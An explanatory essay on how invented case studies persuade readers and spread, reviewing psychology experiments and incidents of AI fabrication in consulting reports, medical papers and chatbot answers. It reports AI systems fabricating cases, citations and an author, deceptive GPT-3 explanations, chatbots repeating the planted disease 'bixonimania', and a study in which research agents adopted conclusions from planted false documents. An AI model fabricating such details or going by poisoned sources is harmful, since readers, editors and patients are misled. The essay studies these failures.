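People often judge a specific claim to be more probable than a general one that includes it. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described a woman called Linda, who was 31, single, outspoken and bright, had studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination. They asked 142 students whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. The second can't be more probable, but 85% of the students chose it. When the researchers left out the description and called her only a "31-year-old woman", almost everyone avoided this mistake.

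Some students may have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist, which would make their answer reasonable. Other experiments avoid this problem by showing each person only one version. In 1982 Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983, and their answers averaged 0.14%. The other group estimated the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a break in relations, and their answers averaged 0.47%. The online essay *Conjunction Fallacy* points out that nobody in the first group could have read the question as "a break but no invasion", because their question didn't mention an invasion.

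The invasion made the break seem more likely because it supplied a cause. Another of the experiments tested whether adding an unrelated detail would have the same effect. Students read about a Mr F, picked at random from a health survey, and 58% thought he was more likely to have had a heart attack and be over 55 than to have had a heart attack. When the age belonged to an unrelated Mr G, only 29% made the mistake of rating the combination as more likely than the heart attack alone.

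Case studies in explainers nearly always supply a cause. "Wound infections halved at a hospital in Leeds" leaves a reader wondering why. A longer version that credits the bells gives her a reason, so she may find it easier to believe. Tversky and Kahneman tested forecasts, diagnoses and descriptions of people, so applying their findings to case studies is an extrapolation.

Knowing the subject did little to prevent the error. The researchers asked 103 hospital doctors to rank symptoms by how likely a patient with a condition such as a blood clot in the lungs was to have them. On average, 91% of the rankings put a rare symptom combined with a common one above the rare symptom alone. Training in statistics helped more, at least when the two statements about Linda appeared together. Only 36% of graduate students who had taken several statistics courses got that version wrong.

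People also make the mistake much less often when they estimate numbers of cases instead of probabilities. An editor can use this by imagining a hundred case studies like the one in front of her and asking how many would have every detail right.

### Detail as a sign that the writer knows

The conjunction rule says that adding details can't make a whole story more likely. But a reader may care only about the story's core, and details can make the core more likely. If a colleague says that a hospital tried bells and can name the ward, he has probably read about it somewhere.

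How strongly a detail suggests that a case is genuine depends on how much more often such details appear in genuine cases than in invented ones. Suppose that 80% of people describing a genuine case give an exact percentage, but only 40% of people inventing one do, because the rest are afraid that somebody will check. (These figures are made up.) An exact percentage then doubles the odds that the case is genuine. That fear doesn't apply to a language model. If it gives a percentage in 80% of both its genuine and its invented cases, the percentage is no evidence that a case is genuine. Readers who have learned from people to treat detail as a sign of knowledge will therefore trust the model too much.

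An experiment with mock jurors suggests that people do reason this way. Brad Bell and Elizabeth Loftus gave college students a summary of a criminal case in which the prosecution's witness said the defendant did it and the defence's witness said he didn't. Some students read that the defence witness recalled the culprit dropping "a few store items", while others read that she recalled a box of Milk Duds and a can of Diet Pepsi.

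The sweets made a large difference in one condition. Bell's *Are People Influenced by Trivial Details?* reports that when the prosecution's witness said she couldn't remember the items, 47% of students voted to convict after the vague testimony and 6% after the detailed testimony. When nobody asked her about the items, the detail had no significant effect. Students seem to have treated the sweets as evidence about which witness had the better memory for a face. That may be a poor inference, because in an earlier study Bell cites, people who identified a culprit correctly remembered peripheral details less well than others did.

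A reader of a single explainer is closer to the condition in which detail had no clear effect, because she can't compare it with an account from someone who doesn't remember the details. But a person who puts the same question to two chatbots may get a story about Leeds from one and "I don't know of a documented case" from the other, which looks much more like the condition with the large effect. The task of raters who compare two answers during post-training also looks much more like that condition.

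Detail doesn't have a consistent effect across studies. Bell also reports four studies, published in 1994, in which minor details didn't significantly affect how honest people seemed.

### A failed replication

A related claim is that concrete wording alone makes a statement seem truer. In 2010 Jochim Hansen and Michaela Wänke asked 46 people to rate obscure trivia on a scale from "definitely false" to "definitely true". People gave higher ratings to "The poet C. Dickens wrote the play Miss Sara Sampson" than to "The play Miss Sara Sampson is by the poet C. Dickens". (Both are false, since Gotthold Ephraim Lessing wrote it.)

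Across all 52 statements, the effect size (dz) was 0.48. This is the average difference between each person's two sets of ratings, divided by the standard deviation of those differences. If the differences are normally distributed, about 68% of people would rate the concrete statements higher.

Henderson, Vallée-Tourangeau and Simons (2019), in *The Effect of Concrete Wording on Truth Judgements*, repeated the experiment with the original materials, advice from Hansen and about five times as many people. They published their plan before collecting the data.

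| Study | People analysed | Effect (dz) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 2010 | 46 | 0.48 | 0.19 to 0.78 |
| Replication in classrooms | 246 | 0.08 | −0.03 to 0.18 |
| Replication online | 220 | 0.11 | −0.01 to 0.22 |

An effect of 0.08 means only about 53% of people would rate the concrete statements higher. Other researchers had cited the original study about a hundred times, and journalists had passed on its finding as advice for sounding trustworthy.

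The failed replication is a reason to be careful with the Milk Duds result, which is older and also depends on a small change in wording. It doesn't show that details are harmless, because Hansen and Wänke changed a verb and kept the information the same, whereas an invented case study adds information.

### One case against a statistic

An explainer often gives a statistic alongside its case study, and the two may support different conclusions. Researchers usually call the single case an "exemplar" and the statistic a "base rate". Worrell (2006), in *Exemplification of Health Messages in the Media*, summarises a large body of work in which exemplars shaped people's impressions more than base rates did. If that holds for explainers, a reader who learns that bells made no difference in 40 hospitals, and then reads about their success in Leeds, may still favour bells.

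Individual cases do not always outweigh statistics. Worrell's *The persuasive effects of statistical evidence in the presence of exemplars* (2000) set out to extend a 1997 study by Krupat and colleagues, which had found conditions in which the base rate could outweigh the concrete case. All participants saw the same individual cases, with statistics that agreed with them, statistics that contradicted them or no statistics. The statistics substantially affected participants' judgments even alongside the cases.

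Adding an accurate statistic probably limits the damage an invented case can do. This remedy isn't available when the model has invented the statistic too, or when it uses the case because no statistic exists.

### Learning false facts from stories

A reader can also absorb a false fact without deciding to believe it. In *Learning Facts From Fiction*, Marsh, Meade and Roediger (2003) had people read short stories that contained correct and incorrect facts about the real world, then take a general knowledge test. In three experiments, people used both the correct and the incorrect facts from the stories in their answers. Rereading the stories strengthened this effect. After a week, it was strongest for facts that people had been tested on in the first session, so a quiz at the end of a lesson might make students more likely to remember an invented case.

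People knew they had used the stories to answer the questions, but reading the stories also made them more likely to think they had already known the answers. This happened even with wrong answers that hardly anyone gave without having read the story. Someone who has forgotten that a case came from a chatbot has no reason to go back and check it.

Already knowing the right answer didn't help readers much either. In *Creating illusions of knowledge* (2013), people took a test before and after reading stories that contained errors. They picked up errors even on questions they had earlier answered correctly with the highest confidence, and did so equally often whether or not they had known the facts.

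These readers knew that the stories were fiction. Explainers are presented as true, which should make people trust them more, so the experiments may understate how much people would learn from an invented case. But the test questions covered isolated facts. A reader could remember that a hospital in Leeds used bells without concluding that bells prevent infections, and only that conclusion would give a hospital a reason to buy them.

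### Longer answers and more claims

Experiments with AI-written text have found a similar effect of length. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, which are all old models now. Each person saw 40 questions with the model's answers and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

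The researchers varied the length of the explanation for 179 of these people. Long explanations of GPT-3.5's answers had a median of 115 words, short ones had a median of 34, and some responses had no explanation. People were more confident in answers with short explanations than in answers with none, and more confident still when the explanation was long. But the long explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

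The researchers measured how well people could tell right answers from wrong ones using the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the chance that a person gives a higher rating to a randomly chosen right answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. People scored 0.57 when they saw no explanation and 0.54 when they saw a long one, and the data favoured no real difference by about 4 to 1. The models' internal probabilities scored about 0.75 to 0.78 on the same questions, so they contained useful information about the models' mistakes that the explanations did not convey.

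An invented case study makes an explanation longer, and the added length alone could raise readers' confidence. But the extra words in these experiments were mostly reasoning and definitions, and case studies may have a larger or smaller effect.

Researchers studying political persuasion count claims instead of words. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) randomly assigned prompts to chatbots, counted the claims they made and measured participants' attitudes after the conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) cites earlier work in which the number of fact-checkable claims predicted how persuasive a conversation was, and its own results agree. The AI was no more persuasive than the human experts when researchers limited how much it could write, and humans who made more checkable claims were more persuasive than those who made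 fewer.

A claim is "fact-checkable" if somebody could check it, whether or not it is true. An invented case at a named hospital, with a year and two percentages, adds as many such claims as a real one. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) raises a similar worry about falsehood in general, since a model can present many apparent facts for either side. People who make more claims may also be better at arguing in other ways, so the comparison among human persuaders can't show that the claims themselves persuaded anyone.

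### Citations that nobody opens

A citation might reassure readers even if it is irrelevant. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*. They had 303 people each ask a chatbot ten questions and rate their trust in the answers from 1 to 10. Answers came with zero, one or five citations. Some people saw links that a search engine had found for their answer, while others saw links picked at random from those for earlier participants' questions.

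| Citations | Average trust |
|---|---|
| None | 7.73 |
| One | 8.10 |
| Five | 8.17 |

The increase from none to one is small, about 0.16 standard deviations. It is also less certain than the paper suggests, because the analysis treats 3,040 ratings as independent although each person gave about ten of them. If ratings by the same person correlate at 0.3, the formula given earlier for several cases in one explainer reduces the effective sample to about 820. The increase would then be 0.37, plus or minus 0.40, so it could be zero.

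Ding and colleagues also state in their abstract that trust rose even when the citations were random. In their regression, including citations raised trust by 0.39 points and making them random lowered it by 0.27, a net gain of about 0.13. They did not test whether this gain differs from zero, except in a comparison limited to answers whose citations people had checked, where they found no significant difference.

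It is odd that trust fell so much with random links, because few people looked at them. People checked the links for only 193 of 1,976 answers (9.8%), where checking meant moving the mouse over a number to see the address. If only the ratings of checked answers had fallen, they would have had to drop by almost three points each to lower the overall average by 0.27. But checked answers with random links still averaged 7.55. The people who got random links may have been a little less trusting to begin with.

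The low rate of checking is the more useful result for case studies, because an editor could find the errors in KPMG's endnotes for Verbund and JR East only by opening the sources. People in this experiment who had seen an irrelevant link trusted the chatbot no less on later questions.

### False explanations

*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) reports the experiment closest to an invented case study. In it, 1,192 Americans each saw 20 items, either news headlines or trivia. They rated each item from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw an AI system's feedback on it and could then change their rating. Some saw only a verdict of "true" or "false", and others also saw an explanation that GPT-3 had written. About half of the feedback was deceptive.

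According to one false headline, Planned Parenthood, an American organisation that provides abortions, had scheduled an "Abort-a-Palooza" for 2 April. The deceptive explanation called the headline true and described a nationwide bus tour for a campaign named "Abortion Without Apology", with a stop in Raleigh. This example is very close to a fabricated case study that attributes invented actions to a real organisation.

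For news headlines, the results were:

| Deceptive feedback | Belief in false headlines | Belief in true headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdict alone | +0.71 | −1.72 |
| Further change when an explanation came with it | +0.32 | −0.72 |

The explanations therefore did harm beyond that of the wrong verdicts. But they also made the feedback longer, which Steyvers and colleagues found is enough to raise confidence. No version had an equally long but empty explanation, so nobody can tell how much of the 0.32 came from the bus tour and how much from the extra words.

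Danry and colleagues also found that deceptive explanations changed people's minds more than honest ones did. They had not included this comparison in their published plan, and the result may partly reflect how they chose the explanations. They generated several for each item, used an automatic ranking to pick the best and removed those that failed their checks, whereas readers of an AI-written explainer see text that has not been selected this way.

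People who did better on a test of careful thinking were not significantly more resistant to deceptive explanations. Those who said they knew a lot about a topic were slightly more likely to believe a false headline that came with one. Readers believed false headlines less, by 0.35 points, when the explanation would not have supported its verdict even if it were true.

Readers can't identify most invented case studies by checking the reasoning, which can be sound even when the hospital in the example doesn't exist. They have to check whether the case itself is real.

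### Less trust or better judgment

A warning can make readers believe invented cases less without making them better at telling them from real ones. In a hypothetical test, a reader sees four case studies, two real and two invented, and rates how likely each is to be genuine.

| | Real cases | Invented cases | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 80%, 60% | 70%, 50% | 3 of 4 |
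| Warning that makes her doubt everything | 60%, 40% | 50%, 30% | 3 of 4 |
| Warning that helps her judge | 80%, 60% | 50%, 30% | 4 of 4 |

If every real case is paired with every invented one, the AUC is the share of pairs in which she rates the real case higher. A warning that makes her doubt cases in general leaves the AUC at 0.75, while one that improves her judgment raises it to 1. Both lower her average belief in the invented cases from 60% to 40%, so an experiment that showed people only invented cases would count the warnings as equally successful, even though the first also made her distrust the real case of Semmelweis.

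General doubt is sometimes justified. In the experiments on answer length, people who saw the models' ordinary explanations of multiple-choice answers were overconfident, and lowering all their ratings would have made them more accurate on average. But an editor deciding which cases to keep needs to tell real cases from invented ones.

**AI labels.** A label such as "written by AI" applies to a whole text, so it doesn't show which cases in the text are invented. Labels could help readers choose between texts if the labelled ones contain more invented cases, but they could also lead readers to trust unlabelled AI text too much. In *New sources of inaccuracy?*, Shao reports that studies have found mixed effects of disclosure on how accurate people think a text is. When Shao wrote in 2025, the effect of small disclaimers like "AI may make mistakes" on trust was still unknown.

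The best evidence on general warnings comes from fiction, not AI text. In *Learning errors from fiction* (2006), Marsh and Fazio warned students that the stories they were about to read contained errors, but these students relied on the stories as much as students who weren't warned. To test whether following the plot had kept students from looking for mistakes, Marsh and Fazio ran a second experiment in which some students read versions written for 11- and 12-year-olds. That made no difference either.

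Asking readers after each sentence whether it contained a mistake did reduce the errors. Even then, people later repeated 5% of the errors they had pointed out themselves, according to Dreyer's (2013) summary of the work. *The Potential Benefits of Truth Checking as a Learning Activity* (Arcos, Hausman and Storm, 2023) cites three other studies in which checking for truth reduced how much misinformation people took in.

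Checking sentence by sentence works best when readers already know enough to recognise an error. A reader may know that Semmelweis used chlorinated lime but can't know that no hospital in Leeds ever fitted bells. For an unfamiliar case, readers would have to ask after each sentence how they could find out whether it was true, and these experiments didn't test that.

**Stated uncertainty.** A warning can be more useful if it changes from one answer to the next. Steyvers and colleagues had models begin their explanations with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", regardless of the probability the model assigned to its answer. People were more confident in an answer when the wording was more confident. The researchers then kept only the ratings in which the wording matched the probability, for example "I am not sure" when it was low. In this subset, people's confidence matched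 the models' accuracy more closely, and people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

That was a simulation with existing ratings, and people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. A person can know that an answer is doubtful without knowing which of the other options is right. An editor has an easier task because she can leave a doubtful case out.

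People who learn that a claim was wrong often keep using it in their reasoning, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. Remembering the correction isn't always enough to stop this. *Multiple-choice quizzes improve memory for misinformation debunks* reports that the quizzes "do not reduce belief in misinformation".

A reader who believed an invented case has to correct both her belief in the case and any belief she drew from it. If she learns that the hospital doesn't exist, she should also return to what she believed about bells before she read the story, because the story was never evidence that they work. She may well forget to do this, especially if she has since thought of good reasons why bells would work.

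### A test with case studies

None of the experiments described here varied a fabricated case study inside an AI-written explainer, and Shao calls the idea that hallucinations are especially persuasive "speculative". The closest experiments suggest that most readers won't check an invented case, that some will remember it as a fact, and that a general warning won't stop them. It is less certain that the case will change their minds about the subject, because the effects of citations and explanations were modest, some effects of detail disappeared in other studies, and people in the laboratory weren't making decisions that mattered to them.

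A direct experiment could use five versions of the same explainer, each for a different group of readers:

| Version | What it measures |
|---|---|
| No case, with other text of the same length | What readers believe without an example |
| A real case | How much a genuine example adds |
| A fabricated case | Whether readers treat it any differently |
| The same fabricated case, openly hypothetical | Whether the label removes the effect |
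| The fabricated case, followed by a correction | How much influence remains |

Each reader would then rate how likely the method is to work and, if the explainer includes a case, how likely it is that the case happened. The explainers should cover a dozen or more subjects, because readers might react differently to other stories than to one odd story about bells. To measure how well readers tell real cases from fabricated ones, each reader would also need to see both kinds across several subjects.

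The influence that survives a correction is:

remaining influence = (belief after the correction − belief without the case) ÷ (belief with the case − belief without the case)

If the average belief that bells work is 50% without the case, 62% with it and 54% after the correction, a third of the case's influence remains (4 of the 12 points). This fraction means little if the case hardly changed anyone's mind, because the denominator is then close to zero.

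The groups would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two groups at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about:

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

Reliably detecting an effect as small as that of a single citation (d = 0.16) would take 613 people per group, or about 3,100 in all. With 46 people per group, the experiment could reliably detect only effects of about d = 0.58 or larger.

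The researchers would also have to tell participants afterwards which cases were invented, as Danry and colleagues told theirs that some of the AI's feedback had been deceptive. Given the evidence on corrections, a few participants would probably still believe the invented case about the bells.

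## How invented cases spread through reports, journals and chatbot answers

A reader who believes an invented story about a hospital in Leeds fitting bells to its gel dispensers may repeat it in her own article. The next writer to look it up will find two articles about the bells, the second based only on the first.

### Tracing a claim forward

Anyone who wants to correct an invented case has to find out who has repeated it by searching for a distinctive detail. "A bell on every gel dispenser" is a good choice because two writers are unlikely to come up with it separately. "Infections halved" is useless because it appears in thousands of genuine articles. A mistake can work even better than an unusual detail, which is why scholars of medieval manuscripts use shared errors to work out which scribe copied which. Two scribes rarely make the same odd slip by chance.

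The next step is to date each appearance, preferably from archived copies, because a website can change a page without changing its date. Then comes the harder question of how each writer knew. Suppose that a reporter who phones the hospital will publish a confirmation 80% of the time if the story is true and 10% of the time if it is false. Her article multiplies the odds that the story is true by 8. An article copied from the original explainer multiplies them by 1. If an editor starts at odds of 1 to 10 and finds three articles, her conclusion depends almost entirely on where they came from (all these numbers are made up):

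| Origin of the three articles | Odds that the story is true | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Each reporter phoned, independently | 51 to 1 | 98% |
| One reporter phoned and the others copied her | 0.8 to 1 | 44% |
| All three copied the explainer | 0.1 to 1 | 9% |

### Where KPMG's claims went

The easiest claim to trace from KPMG's *Total Experience* is that 55% of chief executives rank AI as their top investment priority. KPMG credited the figure only to "KPMG research". The trade site CX Dive repeated it about a week after the report came out, and so did CX Today's *Modernising the Contact Center for Always On CX*.

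The 55% figure helps identify the articles' source because KPMG published a different figure elsewhere. In its survey of chief executives from the same month, 71% called AI a top investment priority, up from 64% the year before, according to GPTZero. Even KPMG's Irish web page for *Total Experience* gives 71%. A writer who had checked the survey would probably have used 71%, so the two articles that give 55% almost certainly took it from the report, which both credit.

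Both figures could be right, because more people can call AI *a* top priority than call it *their* top priority. But GPTZero couldn't match the 55% to a survey, and the articles that repeated it don't help in finding one.

CXM's *KPMG's Customer Experience Excellence Report Highlights Global CX Trends* also quoted one of the case studies, KPMG's account of Octopus Energy, a British supplier whose Kraken platform supposedly uses AI agents to manage bills, forecast demand and run household appliances. GPTZero rated this as partly supported because the cited article doesn't describe Kraken as working inside homes. Octopus does offer a tariff under which it decides when customers' electric cars charge, so the problem may be more with the citation than with the facts.

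| Claim | Repeated by | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 55% of chief executives rank AI as their top investment priority | CX Dive, CX Today | Doubtful |
| Octopus uses AI agents to run home appliances | CXM | Partly supported by its source |
| UBS and Swiss Federal Railways use AI agents as KPMG described | News reports about the errors | Denied by both organisations |

GPTZero also lists the trade publication Mi3 and a major Czech newspaper among those that covered the report, but doesn't specify which claims the newspaper used. The report had three Czech case studies with endnotes that the newspaper could have used. GPTZero found support for the one about Škoda's voice assistant but couldn't trace the sources for the other two, about a bank and an online shop. ChatGPT-5.5 Thinking and Gemini 3.5 Thinking also cited the report, but GPTZero doesn't specify which claims they repeated. KPMG's report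 did spread, but the repeated claims that can be identified are not the ones that UBS and the others denied.

Those claims were printed again in articles about the mistake. International Accounting Bulletin quoted KPMG's sentences about UBS, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London next to the denials. A program that counted matching phrases would record such articles as more copies of the false story, even though they gave readers the correction.

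The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies in a report designed to sell clients* reports that Edward Tian, GPTZero's chief executive, calls the repeated errors "secondary hallucinations". He argues that big consulting firms' reports are especially likely to spread them because both people and AI systems consider the firms credible.

### Other reports, articles and court filings

All of the Big Four accounting firms have now had to answer for a report with apparent AI errors, but the errors were mostly in references and figures.

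GPTZero examined four reports that PwC Middle East published between 2024 and 2026. According to eWeek's *GPTZero Flags Suspected AI Content and False Citations in PwC Reports* (2026), GPTZero found footnotes to sources that don't exist or don't support the text. One footnote cited a study of air quality in Riyadh that GPTZero couldn't find in the journal named. The closest thing to an invented case was a claim that Denmark, Saudi Arabia, the United States and Australia already used a PwC framework called "Citizen Pulse". GPTZero found no public evidence of this, so the claim is unverified, though it could be true. PwC said it was updating "a limited number of supporting citations".

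In May 2026, EY Canada withdrew a 2025 report on loyalty schemes. According to the accountancy magazine AB, one investigation concluded that up to 60% of the report's references were hallucinated. The report also contradicted itself. Its summary valued the whole market for loyalty points at over $200 billion, including $60 billion to $100 billion in unused points, but a few pages later it valued the unused points alone at more than $200 billion.

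Deloitte gave the Australian government a partial refund for a report with AI-related errors, according to eWeek. A similar incident followed at Deloitte Canada, and the firm submitted amended reports in both countries.

In journalism, the inventions are more often people. News-USA Today featured five imaginary EFF experts. Invented people also appeared in Wired, a much better-known magazine, which withdrew a 2025 feature about couples who married inside video games. Wired later described how an "AI freelancer" had fooled it.

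Invented rulings in court filings are the closest parallel to fabricated case studies, because they describe disputes between named parties that never took place. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for submitting rulings that ChatGPT had made up. Legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court decisions about such filings, and it had more than 500 entries by the end of 2025. Opponents and judges look up the rulings a lawyer cites, so courts probably catch a larger share of invented cases than readers of consulting reports do.

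### Fabricated references in medical papers

The best count of invented sources comes from medicine. *Fabricated citations* (Topaz, Roguin, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), a letter to The Lancet, reports an audit of about 2.5 million papers led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University. The papers came from PubMed Central's open-access collection and dated from 1 January 2023 to 18 February 2026, according to the University of Eastern Finland, which took part in the audit.

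The team's software looked for 97.1 million references in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar, and counted a reference as fabricated if it appeared in none of them. A reference to a real work with the wrong identifier counted as an ordinary error, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*. The team also used AI to set aside references that only looked wrong, for instance because an author had shortened a title.

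This left 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers, or about one reference in 24,000. The yearly figures, from HealthDay, rise steeply:

| Period | Papers with a fabricated reference | Fabrication rate per 10,000 papers |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 | about 4 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 | 51.3 (last quarter) |
| First seven weeks of 2026 | 1 in 277 | 56.9 |

The first column gives the share of papers with fabricated references. The second presumably counts every fabricated reference, including several in the same paper, because its rate of 56.9 is higher than one paper in 277, or about 36 in 10,000. According to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), fabricated citations increased twelvefold in two years. That figure seems to come from the second column, since the share of affected papers rose about tenfold.

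The software's precision was 91%, so roughly 360 of the 4,046 references may be false alarms. If these were spread evenly over the papers, they would add about 1.5 per 10,000 in every period, more than a third of the 2023 rate but less than 3% of the early 2026 rate, and the real increase would be steeper than the reported one. Precision does not measure how many fabricated references the software missed.

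Topaz and colleagues mention deliberate misconduct and paper mills, businesses that sell fake research, as causes alongside AI. But the timing fits the spread of chatbots, and earlier studies they cite found that 30% to 69% of the references language models wrote on biomedical subjects were fabricated.

Few journals have acted. Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4% of the papers his team flagged remain uncorrected, which means about 45 have been corrected. In one flagged paper, 18 of the 30 references were fake, and other papers have already cited some of those fakes.

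The audit looked up the references without checking what they were cited for, so these figures are not a count of fabricated case studies. An author who describes a trial at a named hospital and cites a nonexistent paper for it has probably passed on an invented case, but one who cites the same paper for "handwashing prevents infection" hasn't. The audit would also miss a false story with a real source, such as KPMG's story about Verbund.

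### Fictional patients with real references

Since 2000 the Canadian journal *Paediatrics & Child Health* has published short columns linked to a national programme that tracks rare childhood conditions, and each column describes a patient. In February 2026 the journal announced corrections to 138 of them, stating that the patients were fictional. People had written the cases, many of them long before chatbots existed. A citation of one of these columns would pass a check that the source exists.

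The programme had asked doctors to make up teaching cases for columns in the Canadian Paediatric Society's journal. In *Separating fact from fiction* (2026), the society apologised because everyone who oversaw the columns had failed to tell readers that the cases were invented. The journal's instructions to authors first mentioned "fictional" cases in 2015, according to the Investigative Journalism Bureau's *'Deeply troubling': Pediatric journal's fictional cases affect more than 2,000 studies*. Until at least 2012, the journal had described the columns as "short clinical examples" drawn from its surveys.

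Editor-in-chief Joan Robinson defended most of them as routine, according to AusDoc's *Medical journal acknowledges 138 case reports were works of fiction*. They concerned well-known conditions, she said, for which a single case would never "generate any interest or ever be cited". Other researchers did cite them, although the counts differ:

| Count | Source | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| 218 | Gizmodo | Citations of 61 of the 138 columns, from the database Semantic Scholar |
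| At least 117 | Investigative Journalism Bureau | Citations in peer-reviewed publications |
| At least 2,194 | Investigative Journalism Bureau | Citations of the papers that had cited the columns |

A count of 218 citations can't show that researchers accepted the invented cases, though Gizmodo's *Medical Journal Admits 138 of Its Case Reports Were Entirely Made Up* describes the columns as having been cited "as fact" that many times. The columns also reported on real surveys, so a researcher may have cited one for its survey results without relying on the invented patient. Finding out would require reading each citing paper.

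The figure of 2,194 is weaker still. A paper on pain relief might cite a fictional baby in one sentence, and a later paper might cite the first only for its advice on ibuprofen. The later paper is counted among the 2,194 even though it took nothing from the fictional case. The figure is best read as an upper limit on the number of papers the cases could have reached in two steps, among the citations the Bureau found.

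The blanket correction also introduced at least one error. Farah Abdulsatar, a paediatrician at Western University in Ontario, objected that her case was real, but anyone who looks up her paper will still read that its patient never existed. She told Gizmodo that the editor had accepted the blame for missing this but had said it was difficult to fix.

### An invented disease

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, made up a disease to show her students how information gets into language models. The disease, bixonimania, supposedly turned people's eyelids pink after too much screen time. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* reports that her team put out two blog posts and two preprints (papers that no reviewer has checked) in early 2024.

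The preprints contained many clues that they were fake. They listed a lead author named Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, which means roughly "lying loser", at a nonexistent university in a nonexistent city. The acknowledgements thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise, and the Sideshow Bob Foundation was listed as one of the funders. One paper stated outright that it and its 50 patients were made up.

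By April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot was calling bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini was attributing it to blue light. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit. Some of these answers responded to questions that named the disease, which makes the mistake easier to understand. Osmanovic Thunström says in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* that when she described only the symptoms, the chatbots began with real conditions such as allergies and conjunctivitis. They brought up bixonimania after she had ruled those out and mentioned screens.

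At least one peer-reviewed paper also cited a preprint and named bixonimania as an emerging condition. Its authors can hardly have read the preprint. Osmanovic Thunström believes this citation then led chatbots to state more firmly that the disease was real, though she describes no test that separates the citation's effect from that of the original posts.

The experiment shows that a few pages can be enough to get an invented condition into chatbots' answers and a journal, but it doesn't measure how often that happens. It is also a severe example of a lost label, because the authors had stated plainly that the patients were made up, and both the chatbots and the citing paper left that out.

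### How a search returns an invented case

Osmanovic Thunström attributes the result mainly to training data, pointing to Common Crawl, a huge public collection of web pages that developers use to train models. But the chatbots were repeating claims about the disease within months of the first posts, and Copilot could search the web. Search may be the simpler explanation, at least for Copilot. Her test couldn't establish whether the claims came from training or search.

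A chatbot connected to a search engine can repeat a new story without being retrained. Software turns the user's question into search queries, then copies passages from some of the resulting pages into the text that the model continues. A page about the bells in Leeds could therefore turn up in an answer soon after a search engine indexes it, and it would stop turning up if the page and its copies disappeared. If the software copies the paragraph about pink eyelids but not the disclaimer that the patients are made up, the model has no disclaimer to pass on.

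Corrections can spread the same way. A chatbot that searches for bixonimania today should find plenty of articles about the hoax, but no such articles exist for an invented hospital that nobody has exposed.

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, measured how often research agents accept a false document when it is among the pages they can search. They gave each of 100 research tasks a false conclusion and had a language model, DeepSeek-V4 Pro, write documents supporting it, varying each document's style and the prestige of the invented institution behind it. After checks, they had 5,933 documents, which they put into the agents' private search results so that nothing false went onto the public web.

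The experiment tested two open-source agents, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each with three different language models. A report counted as a failure only if it endorsed the false conclusion as its own. No reports failed without a planted document, but an average of 54.7% failed with one. Planting more documents made little difference, with failure rates of 61.0% for three and 58.3% for five.

Gemini Deep Research, a commercial agent from Google, did better with one document, at 27%, but its rate rose to 54% with three. The same model had written all three to support the same falsehood, so they weren't independent confirmation. The agent seems to have made the same mistake as an editor who counts copied articles as separate sources, though the study doesn't show why the rate rose.

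The source's apparent status mattered a good deal:

| Planted documents | Open-source agents | Gemini Deep Research |
|---|---|---|
| From a prestigious institution | 61.0% | 54% |
| From a middling one | 57.7% | 46% |
| From an obscure one | 46.2% | 8% |
| Written as a research paper | 61.0% | 54% |
| Written as a blog post | 53.0% | 41% |
| Written as a news article | 44.0% | 34% |
| Written as a social media post | 37.5% | 28% |

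A glossy report from a Big Four firm would presumably rank near the top of both lists, although the study didn't include one. Agents were influenced by when they read a document, but hardly by its position in the search results. The open-source agents adopted the false conclusion in 40.5% of reports when the document arrived at the start of their research and in 85.5% when it arrived just before they wrote up their findings. An agent that reads the document early may still find better sources.

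The agents' own language models could recognise these documents as false. Zhu and colleagues kept a document only if five models, including the three that ran the open-source agents, each searched for evidence and judged it misleading. Yet the same models accepted the false conclusions while working on a longer task. Editors may therefore catch some false sources by asking a model to check a suspicious one separately, rather than relying on it to notice the problem while writing a report.

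The 54.7% rate applies when a relevant and persuasive false document is already within the agent's reach, so it is not the share of all AI reports that contain a falsehood. If 2% of real tasks met that condition (a hypothetical figure), about 1.1% of reports would adopt the falsehood. The false conclusions weren't necessarily case studies, as one pilot document forecast the growth of China's trust industry.

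For another pilot document, the researchers gave the model GLM-5 the name of an institution to use as the source. The model also invented an author, "Dr. Elena Rostova", without being asked.

### Harm and undetected cases

The invented case linked to the most serious harm was made up by a person, not a model. One of the Canadian columns, from 2010, described "baby boy blue", an infant supposedly poisoned by opioids in his mother's breast milk after she took codeine. One of its two authors admitted to The New Yorker in January 2026 that the case was invented, which led to the 138 corrections.

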